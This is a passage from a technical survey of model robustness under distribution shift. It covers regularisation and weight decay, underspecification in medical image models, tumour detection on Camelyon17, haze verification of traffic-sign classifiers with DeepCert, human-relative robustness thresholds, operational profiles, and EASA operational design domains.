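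The general part multiplies the second value by the same number w at each of k reasoning steps, and w cannot exceed 1.1. With one step, the total multiplier can reach only 1.1 instead of 2, so the error after the shift is at least 0.81. With eight steps, a w of about 1.09 is enough. The penalty on that w is only about 0.000012, much smaller than the penalty for memorising, and by the theorem the error after the shift is below 0.056. Training error is below 0.006 in both cases, so the difference would hardly show on ordinary validation data.

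Whether the theorem is useful depends on its conditions. In the earlier bird example, the background had a strength of 10 and the bird a strength of 1. A weight of b on the background adds λb² to the penalty and produces an output of 10b, so the smallest possible a is 100/λ. A model that uses only the bird has ρ = λ. The upper limit on the squared error is then about 600, whereas a model that always answered 0 would have an error of 1. The theorem still holds, but this limit is too high to be useful, because the penalty for a given output is smaller when the model uses the background than when it uses the bird.

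Xue and colleagues acknowledge that natural-looking shortcuts may persist if the regulariser does not discourage them enough. Their experiments support the effect of longer reasoning but do not isolate the effect of regularisation, because they varied the length of reasoning and not the penalty. In one experiment, a language model trained on polynomial equations was most accurate on them with a limit of 256 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, while its accuracy on a different kind of arithmetic kept rising up to a limit of 4,096. An engineer who wants to apply the theorem must also know which mechanism generalises in the desired way, since harmful behaviour can generalise too, as it did in emergent misalignment.

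### Weight decay in language models

Language-model training also nearly always includes weight decay, which is in effect an ℓ2 penalty. But in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2024), D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that it is "never useful as an explicit regularizer" in modern networks. A large language model is trained on most of its text only once, so it has less opportunity to memorise. The researchers found that weight decay instead makes training more stable and lowers the training loss.

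Weight decay can also make a model easier to fine-tune. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and safety training. For reasoning tasks, the best setting was 1.0 in models trained on 20 tokens per weight and 0.3 in a model trained on 140, compared with the usual 0.1. Some models with a worse pretraining loss did better after fine-tuning, so choosing weight decay by pretraining loss can lead to a worse fine-tuned model even without a distribution shift.

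Neither result shows robustness to shift. Training loss and stability concern the data that the model learns from. Han and colleagues tested each model on the task they had just fine-tuned it for, so their scores measure how well a model adapts when developers have examples of the new conditions. To test robustness to an unanticipated shift, they would have had to measure the fine-tuned models under conditions that the fine-tuning examples did not cover.

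## Medical image models with equal test scores and unequal behaviour

Developers usually test a medical image model on held-out images from the same source as its training images. Models that score equally well on this test can perform differently on images from a new camera or hospital. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to underspecification. The paper calls the full procedure of training and validating a model a "pipeline", and a pipeline is underspecified if it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance.

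An underspecified pipeline can produce a model that works well in the clinic, but nothing in the procedure ensures this. The result may depend on the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

### What the data and the regulariser leave open

Suppose that a tumour detector uses two measurements, one of cell shape and one of stain colour, and that in the training images both always equal the correct answer. Any model whose two weights add up to 1 fits the data perfectly. A small ℓ1 penalty hardly changes this, because the absolute weights add up to 1 whether the model uses only shape, only colour or any mixture of the two. The starting weights can therefore determine which solution training reaches. An ℓ2 penalty leaves one solution, a weight of 0.5 on each measurement, because the squared weights then add up to 0.5, compared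 with 1 for a model that uses only one measurement.

Suppose a new hospital uses a darker stain, which raises the colour measurement by 1 without changing the tissue. The model's error then equals its weight on colour, which is 0.5 with the ℓ2 penalty and anything from 0 to 1 with the ℓ1 penalty. A pathologist would want all the weight on shape, but neither the data nor either penalty favours that solution. As with the annotated X-rays, the ordinary test cannot detect the problem.

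An underspecified pipeline may not consistently produce models that rely on the same features, so a developer could train a model that works at the new hospital, retrain it with only the random seed changed, and get one that fails there. With the bird photographs, by contrast, a strong weight penalty consistently led models to rely on the background.

### New cameras and different skin types

D'Amour and colleagues tested for this in two research pipelines, one that detected diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina and one that recognised common skin conditions from ordinary photographs. They trained ten models with each pipeline, changing only the seed, and then ran stress tests, which use data chosen to expose failures that an ordinary test misses. They tested the eye models on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data, and measured the skin models'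 accuracy separately for patients with different skin types.

The ten eye models scored almost the same on ordinary test images. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) reports that the seed caused wider variation on the new camera than the ordinary test would suggest. The 2020 preprint gives a p-value of 0.007 for this difference. A significance test is needed because there were only 287 examples from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the comparison set. If each model's mistakes fell at random, the scores would spread about 3.6 times as widely on the smaller set even if the camera made no difference.

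The evidence on skin type is weaker. Overall accuracy was again stable across seeds. The extra variation had a p-value of 0.03 for skin type IV but 0.29 for type II, so the type II variation could easily be due to chance. Correcting for these two comparisons alone would raise the type IV p-value to about 0.06. Laypeople trained by dermatologists estimated the skin types from photographs, so some labels may be wrong.

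The graphs for both pipelines show each model's deviation in standard deviations of the ordinary test scores. They therefore show that the seed mattered more on some stress tests than on the ordinary test, but not how many more patients would have received a wrong diagnosis.

The effect was clearer in a larger experiment on everyday photographs, which compared fifty ResNet-50 networks that differed only in seed. Their accuracy on ImageNet was practically the same, but it varied by orders of magnitude more on some ImageNet-C corruptions. A network that did well on one corruption did not necessarily do well on another. Networks pretrained on 300 million images showed a similar pattern when the fine-tuning seed changed.

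Two recent medical studies have repeated parts of this experiment, though neither reproduces the camera test. *MVC-Bench* (2026) trained medical vision-language models, which process images and text together, with three seeds each, and measured how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy. The effect of the seed depended strongly on the underlying network. *Nanopath* (2026) found much less variation in models pretrained on microscope images of tissue. With three seeds each, one training recipe scored about 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.0023, and another scored about 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.0004. These scores combine results from many tests, so a stable total could hide larger differences on a particular scanner or stain.

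### Tumour detectors at a new hospital

Larger differences appear in Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients at five hospitals. The benchmark suite *WILDS* (2020) turned it into a test of distribution shift. A model predicts whether the centre of a 96 by 96 pixel patch contains tumour tissue. The standard version trains models on 302,436 patches from three hospitals and tests them on patches from the other two. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and earlier research suggests that staining is the main source of variation. This is mostly a covariate shift, because the stain doesn't affect whether the tissue contains a tumour.

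*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a typical result for a network trained from scratch with weight decay and random flips. The network was 96.6 per cent accurate on held-out patches from the training hospitals, but 78.7 and 67.3 per cent at the two new hospitals. Tumour and normal patches are equally common, so random guessing would be 50 per cent accurate.

The seed also has a large effect. *WILDS* reports that scores at the new hospital have a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points across ten seeds. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two runs of the same procedure would differ by about 7 points on average. A researcher who compares two regularisers using one run of each could easily mistake a lucky seed for a better method.

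*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compared many kinds of network on the same data. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50 to 95 per cent at the new one. The variation remained wide when each model's score was averaged over ten runs, so seeds explain only part of it. Taori and colleagues could predict a standard model's accuracy on newly collected everyday photographs almost perfectly from its ordinary score, but that relationship does not hold for the hospital data. *Accuracy on the Line* suggests that the similarity between patches from the same slide or hospital may contribute to the variation, and the whole benchmark contains only 50 slides.

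Early stopping shows how hard it is to choose λ without target data. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) treats the number of training passes as the regularisation strength. In one run, the stopping point selected by ordinary validation gave 53.1 per cent accuracy at the new hospital, while the best available one gave 73.2 per cent. The better stopping point could be identified with a rule that used unlabelled images from that hospital.

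### Results for regularised training

Some current models do much better on Camelyon17, but general-purpose regularisation does not appear to be the main reason. In a comparison in *HypCBC* (2026), plain training reached 94.0 per cent at the test hospital, compared with 93.9 per cent for RandAugment, which applies random image transformations, and 92.7 per cent for AugMix. All three scored far above the 67.3 per cent of the network trained from scratch, so the choice of network and the rest of the training procedure can matter more than adding one of these regularisers.

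Training on a single hospital is harder. *MorphGen* (2025) trained models on each of the five hospitals in turn and averaged the results.

| Training method | Average accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| Plain training | 62.4 |
| RSC, which suppresses the features a network relies on most | 62.3 |
| Random variation of stain colours (RandStainNA) | 63.6 |
| Conversion of images to a common stain (Macenko) | 73.3 |
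| Plain training with augmentation | 85.5 |
| MorphGen, guided by the form and structure of the tissue | 95.4 |

Of these methods, RSC is the closest to regularisation without knowledge of the shift, and it did not help. Random stain colours, which use the knowledge that stains vary, added little more than a point. The best method used knowledge of what pathologists look for, which remains relevant when the stain changes. The figures come from the paper that proposed the best method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

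Another approach learns how images differ between hospitals and penalises a classifier whose answers change with those differences. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that this approach beat the baselines on Camelyon17 by more than 20 points. The regulariser is fitted to the application and needs examples of the variation. The researchers also chose the final model using images from a hospital outside the training set, so the result does not show how well the approach works when only data from the training hospitals is available.

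### When the meaning of the data changes

Unlike a new stain, which changes how tissue looks, other changes in a hospital can alter what the data imply. D'Amour and Heller describe models that predict acute kidney injury from electronic health records. The random seed affected how much these models relied on physiological signals, which reflect the state of the patient's body, and how much on operational ones, which reflect how the hospital works.

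Suppose one hospital orders a blood test only when doctors suspect kidney trouble, and 30 per cent of tested patients have it. Another hospital tests everyone, and 5 per cent have it. For a model that uses only the fact that a test took place, this is a concept shift. No penalty on the weights can recover the 5 per cent figure from the first hospital's records. A model that uses the patient's physiology might still work at the second hospital, even if both models had the same score at the first.

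Unlike images, health records are tabular data, arranged in rows and columns. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) points out that researchers had paid little attention to shift in tabular data, even though it is used in medical diagnosis and credit scoring. Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong, who introduced the WhyShift benchmark the same year, argued that the field needs a language for describing shifts, and used tabular datasets to illustrate the point. Such a language would help because covariate and concept shifts need different remedies. For a concept shift like the one in the kidney example, a developer needs different variables or new labelled records.

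### Choosing stress tests for a clinic

Much of what a general definition of robustness leaves unspecified is known in a clinical setting. A hospital knows which cameras, scanners and stains it uses, which patients it treats and which mistakes are most harmful. Two models that each make 30 errors on 1,000 patients have the same accuracy, but the consequences are very different if one misses 20 tumours and the other misses 5. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) chose its measures for Camelyon17 because a missed tumour carries the highest clinical risk.

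Once we know which variation matters, we still need a way to test for it. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of predicting how chest X-ray classifiers would perform on images from a different scanner. The usual way is to change an image's brightness, contrast, sharpness or blur. The other uses a generative model to redraw a patient's X-ray as if another scanner had taken it, while largely preserving the anatomy.

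Eighteen pneumonia classifiers, covering three network designs, three seeds and both choices of training scanner, were trained on images from one scanner type and tested on real images from another. Training used early stopping and a wide range of augmentations, including blur and colour changes. Performance still fell substantially on images from Philips scanners, although it rose on images from the other scanner type. Tests with simple perturbations consistently underestimated the fall. One likely reason, as on ImageNet-C, is that the perturbations resemble the augmentations used in training.

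The redrawn images predicted the direction of the change in performance for every combination of model and scanner. Predicted and real changes had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best simple perturbation. This is partly because performance fell on one scanner and rose on the other, so any test that got both directions right would correlate well. A rank correlation of 0.49 suggests that the method is less reliable for choosing between similar models. For mammograms, the method predicted the right direction in 96 per cent of cases but underestimated the size of the changes, especially for one scanner.

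The generative model was trained on images from the target scanners, but not on their diagnoses. This approach therefore requires knowing which scanner will be used and obtaining images from it beforehand. A hospital replacing its equipment could do this, but a manufacturer could not do it for scanners that do not yet exist.

The main objection to stress tests is that they cover only the variations on a list, so good results may be weak evidence of how a model handles anything else. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarised a Stanford laboratory's work on more than 500 models for recognising animals, cancer and types of land use. Almost every change to training improved only one of five measures of reliability. For example, augmentation improved accuracy on slightly different data but did not clearly help models recognise completely unfamiliar inputs. Pretraining was the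 main exception. It generally improved the reliability measures but slightly reduced ordinary accuracy.

D'Amour and Heller accept that the list will never be final, because the requirements and the world keep changing, and recommend revising the tests repeatedly. They also point to external validation, the established medical practice of testing a model on data from elsewhere. This helps with the objection because images from a real hospital contain its peculiarities, including those nobody thought to list. But success at one hospital does not guarantee success at the next. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trained sets of models on Camelyon17, forcing them to use different features, and found that each model traded off performance between the test hospitals differently.

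Testing at the hospital that will use the model is more informative. In the same paper, accuracy on fewer than 1,000 labelled patches from the new hospital correlated at 0.9987 with accuracy on all its test patches. A modest sample could therefore have identified the best model there, which ordinary validation could not do without further assumptions. The correlation is probably higher than it would be for new patients, because neighbouring patches from the same few slides look alike. The sample also covers only the hospital's current practice, so staff would have to repeat the test if the laboratory changed its stain or bought a new scanner.

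## Traffic sign recognition in haze

A carmaker cannot photograph every road sign in every density of haze, but it can add computed haze to ordinary photographs and measure how much each model tolerates. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a method for comparing image classifiers in *DeepCert*. Two of them, Paterson and Calinescu, had also written, with Ashmore, the survey that called contextual robustness an open challenge (ML06).

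Researchers who verify neural networks usually express robustness as a distance in pixel values. DeepCert instead expresses it as a level of haze, blur or contrast, which an engineer can compare with conditions on the road.

### The haze formula

To add haze, DeepCert replaces each pixel x with

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

where C is the colour of the haze and ε is its level, between 0 and 1. At ε = 0 the photograph is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a single flat colour. Suppose that a sign has dark digits of brightness 0.1 on a pale background of 0.9, and that the haze has a brightness of 0.8. At ε = 0.5 the digits become 0.45 and the background 0.85, so the difference between them halves from 0.8 to 0.4. At ε = 0.7 it is only 0.24.

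Paterson and colleagues call ε a proxy for haze density. To relate it to a real road, an engineer also needs the distance to the sign. In the standard physical model of uniform fog, the share of a sign's light that survives a distance d is about e^(−3d/V), where V is the visibility, so ε is about 1 − e^(−3d/V). With a visibility of 100 metres, ε is about 0.78 when the sign is 50 metres away and 0.45 at 20 metres. A car approaching a sign through steady fog therefore encounters a range of haze levels.

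### Searching for the level that causes an error

DeepCert first checks that the model classifies the clear photograph correctly. It then tests a haze level of ε = 0.5, followed by 0.75 if the model is right or 0.25 if it is wrong. Each test halves the interval in which the change from right to wrong must lie. For road signs, Paterson and colleagues stopped once the interval was narrower than 0.002, which takes nine tests. The search finds a level at which the model still classifies the sign correctly and a slightly higher one at which it does not. The image at the higher level is a counterexample that an engineer can compare with normal driving conditions.

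Repeating the search for every test photograph gives a curve of accuracy against haze. This is fast, but it checks only the haze levels that the search visits. A model could misread a sign in thin haze, read it correctly in thicker haze and misread it again in even thicker haze.

Formal verification covers every level up to some maximum p at once. Paterson and colleagues used Marabou, a program that takes a network and a set of constraints and looks for values that satisfy all of them. The constraints are that

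- ε lies between 0 and p,
- each pixel follows the haze formula for that ε,
- the outputs are the ones the network computes from those pixels, and
- some wrong label scores at least as high as the right one.

If no values satisfy all the constraints, the network classifies that photograph correctly at every haze level up to p. Any values that do satisfy them are a counterexample. The method works because, for a fixed photograph, each pixel varies linearly with the haze level ε, and many networks are piecewise linear. But it is slow and limits the kinds of network and perturbation that engineers can analyse.

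Paterson and colleagues compared the two approaches on 30 photographs of one speed sign, using their two simplest sign models. The results agreed every time. They repeated the comparison on photographs from CIFAR-10 and found an exception. One model mistook a truck for a car at ε = 0.0723, recognised it again at 0.18 and mistook it for a bird at 0.365. Testing had reported only the second error. The search must have found a correct answer at 0.25 and then tested only denser haze, so it missed the first error. Such exceptions are rare in these small samples, but this one occurred in thin haze, which a car would meet far more often than thick haze.

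### Six models compared

For the main experiment, Paterson and colleagues used photographs of signs for seven speed limits from a collection of German traffic signs. The test set had 4,110 photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. They trained two models at each of three levels of complexity. The most complex were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture.

| Model | Type of network | Accuracy on clear images |
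|---|---|---|
| 1A | Small and simple | 0.816 |
| 1B | Small and simple | 0.847 |
| 2A | Large and simple | 0.868 |
| 2B | Large and simple | 0.866 |
| 3A | Convolutional | 0.988 |
| 3B | Convolutional | 0.984 |

Model 3A would come out ahead on an ordinary test, although its lead over 3B is only about 16 photographs. Above a haze level of roughly 0.7, however, 3B was more accurate. In the physical model above, a sign 40 metres away has this much haze in front of it when visibility is 100 metres. Among the four simple networks, 2A was the most accurate on clear images, but its accuracy fell so quickly that others did better in even a little haze.

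The ranking changed again when Paterson and colleagues altered the contrast. Model 3B now did better than 3A, and 2B, which had coped fairly well with haze, did poorly. Their contrast formula replaces x with

(x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε)

and cuts off any result below 0 or above 1. Apart from the cut-off, this is the haze formula in reverse, with a mid-grey haze. Haze brings light and dark closer together and this change drives them apart, so there is little reason to expect the same model to be best at both. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional networks were far more accurate than the simple ones under most conditions, yet they fell behind them in heavy blur.

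Averages over all the signs also hide differences between speed limits. In thin haze, model 3B misread several photographs of one limit that 3A read correctly. Paterson and colleagues suggest looking for what such photographs have in common, then collecting more training data or planning for the weakness when the model is in use. They also suggest that a car with a haze sensor could switch between models as conditions change.

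Recognition of one speed limit seemed almost immune to haze in both convolutional models because both give that limit as their answer when haze reduces the picture to a flat colour. The accuracy curve counts this as success, although a car that reports a speed limit from a blank picture is dangerous. A measure for use on the road should give credit for recognising that no sign is visible.

Paterson and colleagues did not compare regularisers, but their curves could be used to do so. An engineer could train a model at each of several penalty strengths and keep the one that performs best in haze, though haze would then be an anticipated shift.

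### Why the pixel measure can mislead

Marabou can also find the smallest amount by which every pixel must be allowed to vary before the model can make a mistake. Paterson and colleagues computed this standard measure for models 1A and 1B and compared it with the amount of haze each model tolerates. They published six of the 30 photographs.

| Photograph | Pixel change causing an error: 1A / 1B | Haze level causing an error: 1A / 1B |
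|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 / 0.006 | 0.623 / 0.525 |
| 114 | 0.002 / 0.002 | 0.451 / 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 / 0.006 | 0.592 / 0.752 |
| 52 | 0.006 / 0.010 | 0.830 / 0.654 |
| 3 | 0.010 / 0.010 | 0.764 / 0.713 |
| 15 | 0.010 / 0.010 | 0.760 / 0.810 |

On photograph 4, model 1B looks three times as robust as 1A by the pixel measure, but it fails in thinner haze. Photograph 52 shows the same reversal, although the paper's text swaps the two models there. On photograph 114, the pixel measure shows no difference, but 1A tolerates twice as much haze as 1B.

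The two measures can disagree because the pixel measure depends on the most harmful combination of tiny changes, whereas haze moves all the pixels towards one colour. If the haze is white, a level of 0.525 changes a black pixel by 0.525, nearly 90 times the change of 0.006 that can make model 1B misread photograph 4. A guarantee for pixel changes large enough to include haze would also have to cover pictures with the digits painted over, as with the stop sign in the section on linear models. The six selected photographs are enough to show that an engineer who cares about haze should measure robustness to haze directly, though they cannot show how often the two measures disagree.

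### The range in which people can recognise the object

DeepCert measures how much haze a model tolerates, but it doesn't determine how much the model should tolerate. One answer is that a model should recognise a sign whenever a person can. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turned this principle into requirements that software can check.

They needed a scale that applies to any photograph, because the same setting can have opposite effects. Brightening a dark picture makes objects easier to see, and brightening a pale one makes them harder to see. They therefore used a published measure of image quality called visual information fidelity (VIF), which is 1 when the altered picture is as good as the original. They defined

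visual change = 1 − VIF

and set it to zero for alterations that people cannot see or that improve the picture. To choose alterations relevant to safety, they consulted a checklist of hazards in computer vision. They settled on eight, among them frost, defocus blur, contrast and Gaussian noise. Haze was not one of them.

About 2,000 people then looked at photographs for 200 milliseconds each, to make the comparison with a machine fair, and said whether they contained a car. For each alteration, Hu and colleagues showed 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs, each to five people, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. They sorted the answers by visual change and found the point at which people's accuracy dropped significantly, which was 0.84 for frost. The first requirement is that a model should be at least as accurate over all frosted photographs up to 0.84 as it is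 on the originals. The second, which can be checked without correct labels, is that the model's answers should stay the same over the range in which people's answers do.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. The test is very strict, so this result is less bad than it sounds. A standard ResNet-50 scored 99.53 per cent on the original photographs and 99.08 per cent on the noisy ones, a drop of 0.45 points with a standard deviation of 0.61. To pass with that much uncertainty, it would have needed to score about one point higher on the noisy photographs than on the originals, which would be more than 100 per cent. Some models trained on CIFAR-10 failed by wider margins. One model's accuracy fell from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent when the contrast changed.

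*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives firmer evidence of a gap between people and machines. This larger experiment tested 7,718 people and 21 models on 14 corruptions, with 16 categories to choose from, and averaged accuracy over the whole scale of visual change from 0 to 1. The five fixed severities in ImageNet-C covered only 33 to 59 per cent of that scale, depending on the corruption. For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C had almost no pictures in the milder half of the scale, so it could rank two models wrongly.

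Shen and colleagues then calculated how much of the human accuracy curve each model matched. With Gaussian noise, no model matched the whole curve, although the best three were more accurate than people once the visual change exceeded 0.85. The gap was largest for blur. On frost, a standard ResNet-50 matched 52 per cent of human performance, and 69 per cent after brief fine-tuning on pictures altered in the same way as the test images.

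Human performance is a reasonable way to set the range, particularly for a machine that takes over a person's task. But the range depends on the task and the pictures. For frost, the threshold was 0.84 on full-sized photographs and 0.61 on the tiny ones in CIFAR-10, so someone would have to repeat the experiment for road signs in haze. The viewing itself would take only about 1,000 seconds for 5,000 answers. A harder problem is that a driver in thick fog slows down and looks again, so the haze in which people can recognise a sign at a glance may be a poor guide to the haze in which a car can safely travel at full speed.

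### Weighting conditions by how often they occur

Another way to define robustness is to weight each condition by how often the system will meet it. Shen and colleagues gave every level of visual change equal weight, but noted that a developer might give more weight to heavy snow for a system used in the Arctic. Software engineers use the term "operational profile" for a full description of how likely each input is in actual use.

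Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combined such a profile with measurements of robustness. The fuller version by Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divides the possible inputs into small cells. If pᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and fᵢ is the probability that the model misclassifies an input from that cell, the overall probability of an error is

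F = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … = Σ pᵢfᵢ

The method uses cells small enough that every input in a cell has the same correct label. It estimates pᵢ from data collected in use, and fᵢ by trying random inputs from the cell. Photographs would need far too many cells for this, so the method compresses each photograph to a few numbers, estimates the profile from those numbers, and tests a random sample of neighbourhoods.

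Weighting the cells by the profile can change the average error considerably. In an artificial example with two-dimensional inputs, the average error over all cells was 0.30 per cent when every cell counted equally and 0.49 per cent when the profile set the weights, because inputs were most common near the boundary between the classes, where the model made most of its mistakes. Weighting can also lower the average error. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that tests which ignore the profile can waste effort on failures that a system would rarely meet.

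In one case study, Dong and colleagues used a small wheeled robot that detected five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training made its model more robust to small changes in the input but lowered its average precision, a measure of detection quality, from 0.98 to about 0.81. They concluded that such a large loss could make the robot less reliable overall, even though adversarial training had reduced the estimated error in their earlier experiments. A method that protects against disturbances can therefore reduce overall reliability if it causes more errors in ordinary conditions.

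The calculation's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the profile. Dong and colleagues assume that the available data represent actual use, but they acknowledge that this may be false because developers often collect similar numbers of examples of every category. A profile can also change after deployment, for instance when a manufacturer starts selling a car in a foggier country.

### An average and a floor

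Suppose that 90 per cent of a car's driving is in light haze, 9 per cent in medium haze and 1 per cent in dense haze. Two hypothetical models have the following accuracies.

| | Light haze | Medium haze | Dense haze | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of driving | 90% | 9% | 1% | |
| Model A | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.957 |
| Model B | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.951 |

Model A's average accuracy over the operational profile is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.09 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.957, which is higher than B's. If signs appear at the same rate in all three conditions, A misreads 4,300 of every 100,000 signs and B misreads 4,900. But A makes 1,800 of its errors in medium haze, twice as many as B. If the manufacturer requires an accuracy of at least 0.85 in medium haze, only B is acceptable.

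Fairly small changes in the weather can also reverse the ranking by average. If medium and dense haze together took up 15 per cent of driving instead of 10, in the same proportion to each other, B would have the higher average, 0.9465 against 0.9455. A floor avoids this problem because it ignores how often each condition occurs, but for the same reason, a manufacturer relying on a floor alone could accept many extra errors in ordinary conditions for a small gain in rare ones. Using the average and the floor together limits both problems.

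A claim of contextual robustness can then be written with five parts:

- the condition that varies, here haze
- the range of levels that the claim covers
- the frequency p(ε) of each level ε in use
- the measure of performance S(ε), here accuracy on speed signs
- the thresholds, one for the average and one for every level

In symbols, the model must satisfy

Σ p(ε)S(ε) ≥ s_average and S(ε) ≥ s_floor for every ε in the range

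This adapts Freiesleben and Grote's template by adding the frequency and replacing the tolerated change in performance with a minimum level.

If the requirement is an average accuracy of at least 0.95 over all driving and at least 0.85 in light and medium haze, B passes and A fails. Neither model comes near 0.85 in dense haze, so the manufacturer would have to stop the car from relying on sign recognition there. When measurements group haze levels into bands, as in this example, a band's average can hide poor results at its denser end. DeepCert's curves help because they show accuracy at each haze level.

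Human eyesight can help set the range of haze, and weather records can supply the frequencies, but the thresholds depend on what happens after an error. Dong and colleagues derive them with fault trees, diagrams of how failures of separate parts combine to cause an accident. An engineer starts with the tolerable accident rate and works back to the classifier's tolerable error rate. A car that checks signs against a map can tolerate more misread signs than one that relies on its camera alone.

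### Combined and learned perturbations

DeepCert applies haze uniformly, as if everything in the image were at the same distance from the camera. Real fog obscures distant objects more than nearby ones. DeepCert also applies one perturbation at a time, although a car may drive through fog at dusk with water on the camera lens. Paterson and colleagues planned to add more realistic models of natural phenomena, including those that affect part of an image, such as raindrops on a lens.

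Some combinations are easy to verify. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) covers noise and brightness together by adding one extra input to the network, which raises or lowers every pixel by the same amount. This doesn't work for noise and contrast, because the pixel values and the contrast factor that multiplies them both vary, and most verification programs can handle only linear operations. Haze with noise would have the same problem, since the haze formula multiplies each pixel by 1 − ε.

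Searching for failures is more flexible than proving their absence. *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition* (2024) uses an optimiser to search for chains of perturbations that make an image segmentation model fail. Rain alone has six settings, including the size, density and angle of the drops. For one group of similar images, the chain was blur, noise, a geometric distortion, zoom, rain and padding. Blur appeared in the chains for all 30 groups, but fog appeared in only three. A search took about 20 hours for a group of 300 images, and one that found no failures would not prove that the model was safe.

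When no simple formula describes a condition, a second network can learn the perturbation from examples. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022), which shares three authors with DeepCert, trained a generative model that takes an image and a short list of numbers z and produces an altered image. It joined this model to the classifier and used Marabou to verify the pair for every z within a distance δ of a typical alteration. For fog on CIFAR-10, it certified 84 of 100 images at δ = 0.1, 64 at 0.2 and 11 at 0.5. For changes in brightness, it certified 86 at 0.5.

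They also compared training methods on handwritten digits. At δ = 0.1, they certified 62.4 per cent of images after plain training, 73.8 per cent after adversarial training and 86.6 per cent after training on images from a generative model of the shift. IRM, the penalty designed to find features that work in every training domain, reached only 37.0 per cent, although it did much better than plain training at δ = 0.05. Knowledge of the shift again gave the best result, and the effect of the IRM penalty depended on the size of the shift.

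As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, this kind of guarantee is limited by the generative model. The proof does not cover a kind of fog that the model never learned to produce. They too trained on computed perturbations rather than real fog, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. δ is a distance between the generative model's internal values, and its scale varies between images, so it cannot be read as a fog density. The method therefore lacks some of what made DeepCert useful to an engineer.

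Progress towards realistic conditions has been slow. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a benchmark with learned perturbations, but it consists of handwritten digits slanted by a generative model. *veriFIRE* (2026) gives a more practical example, a system that detects wildfires. The sensor's manufacturer supplied an exact model of its blur, but the verification software could not easily handle that model, so the researchers trained a small network to imitate it from two position offsets, the spread of the blur and the intensity of the target. They report that the imitation's error is negligible compared with the sensor's noise. The guarantee is much easier to interpret because the perturbation has a physical meaning and comes from the equipment that will be used.

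All these methods require someone to name the condition first. A proof that a model can read signs in any haze up to 0.6 does not show that it can read a sign half covered by snow or a sticker. An operational profile estimated from recorded driving is less restricted, because the recordings include whatever the car encountered, even conditions nobody had listed. But the recordings will miss most rare conditions. If something affects one photograph in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of not containing it.

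## Operating conditions in aviation guidance and the EU AI Act

The operational design domain is the written record of which conditions matter for a system. Someone must decide that haze matters before a manufacturer tests a model in it, and regulators need a similar decision about every condition a whole system may meet before they approve it. The operational design domain is central to the 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The EU AI Act also requires some systems to be robust, but it leaves the conditions almost entirely unspecified.

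### A domain for a camera that finds the runway

EASA distinguishes the operational domain of a whole system from the operational design domain of the machine-learning component inside it. The operational domain might specify that pilots can use a landing aid in daylight. The operational design domain has to be more detailed, because engineers use it to select training data and monitor the data the component receives in flight.

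The concept paper's use cases include a visual landing guidance system, which finds the runway in camera images. The system comes from a project with the company Daedalean. The table gives a simplified, hypothetical domain for such a system.

| Parameter | Range | Images needed | Check during flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to runway | 0.5 to 5 km | The whole range, not just the last kilometre | Satellite position |
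| Angle of descent | 2.5 to 3.5 degrees | Shallow and steep approaches | Position and altitude |
| Light | Sun at least 5 degrees above the horizon | Low sun from ahead and behind | Clock and light sensor |
| Weather | Visibility of at least 5 km, no snow | Clear air, rain and haze | Airport weather report |
| Runway markings | Standard white markings | Fresh, worn and partly covered paint | Airport database |

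Because the parameters interact, separate limits are not enough, so EASA lets the range of one parameter depend on the value of another. When visibility is 5 km, only about 5 per cent of the light from a runway 5 km away reaches the camera, according to the fog formula used earlier for road signs. If the system needs at least 37 per cent, its greatest usable distance is a third of the visibility, which is about 1.7 km when visibility is 5 km and 5 km when visibility is 15 km.

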